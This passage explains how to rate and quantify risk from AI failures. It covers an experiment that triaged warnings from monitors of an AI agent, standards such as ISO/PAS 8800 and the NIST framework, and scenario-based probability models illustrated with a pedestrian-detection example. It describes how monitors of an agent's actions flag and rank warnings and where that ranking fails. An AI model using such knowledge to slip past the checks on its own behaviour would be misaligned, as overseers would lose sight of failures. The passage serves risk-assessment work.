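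The sorting cut the number of warnings for a person to review 43-fold, from 10,453 to 243. But 220 of the 243 came from a monitor that had counted hidden computer files as missing documents, a fault in the simulation, not the agent. Each monitor also had a preset severity level, and the final counts match those presets exactly. The experiment therefore shows that preset severity levels can reduce the number of warnings people read, but not that the warnings they read are the most serious.

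### What AI standards ask for

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. It covers safety-related electronics that use AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. According to ISO, it describes properties of AI systems that a company can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains, which is a different task from rating failures on a scale. The August 2024 draft has a clause on "metrics, measurements and threshold design", which suggests a target such as a maximum share of missed pedestrians rather than a rating from 1 to 10.

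The older ISO 26262 classes still work for the pedestrian example because they rate the dangerous event, which is the same whether the cause is a broken wire or a model error.

Broader AI frameworks mostly concern how an organisation manages risk. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST groups the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and leaves any rating scale to the user. Khlaaf likewise distinguishes ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard for AI that was then still a draft, from an assessment of a particular system's risks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further and, according to Touzet and colleagues, calls on companies that sign it to model systemic risks.

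### Scenarios and probabilities

Touzet and colleagues favour risk models over ratings alone. These models combine a scenario that traces each step from a hazard to a harm with an estimate of how likely and how harmful each step is. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) proposes a framework of this kind for AI agents.

In one possible scenario for the pedestrian failure, a pedestrian has a low sun behind them (1 in 200), the model misses them (1 in 10), and the driver also fails to brake (1 in 5). Multiplying these probabilities gives a collision for 1 in 10,000 of the pedestrians the car should brake for. But the low sun that hides the pedestrian from the camera also dazzles the driver. If the driver fails half the time in that light, the figure is 1 in 4,000, two and a half times as high. The S, O and D ratings cannot record this link between the camera's failure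 and the driver's.

The scenario also shows where a fix would help. If retraining cuts the model's misses from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, the collision becomes ten times rarer, and a company can compare that reduction with the cost of the training. Touzet and colleagues add that analysts can check numerical estimates against incidents and experiments as they accumulate, and can attach a confidence level to each estimate. A team unsure about the driver could report a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 4,000.

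The main objection is that the numbers may be guesses. Because there is little history of AI failures, Touzet and colleagues recommend structured expert judgment, which brings back many of the disagreements that affect ratings. They also warn that people give too much weight to figures that look precise. Some probabilities change because of the system itself. An attacker learns from 100 failed attempts, so a model that treats the 101st as independent of them will underestimate the danger. A risk model also leaves out any scenario that nobody imagined, as an FMEA does with failure modes.

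Detailed scenarios also take time, and an AI product may have hundreds of ways to fail. Touzet and colleagues suggest FMECA as one way to choose which scenarios to estimate numerically. They surveyed five industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that all five combined probabilities with fixed requirements for the worst events. Aviation rules, for example, require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. They want the same combination for AI, but developers cannot yet inspect a trained model well enough to guarantee that it meets such a requirement.
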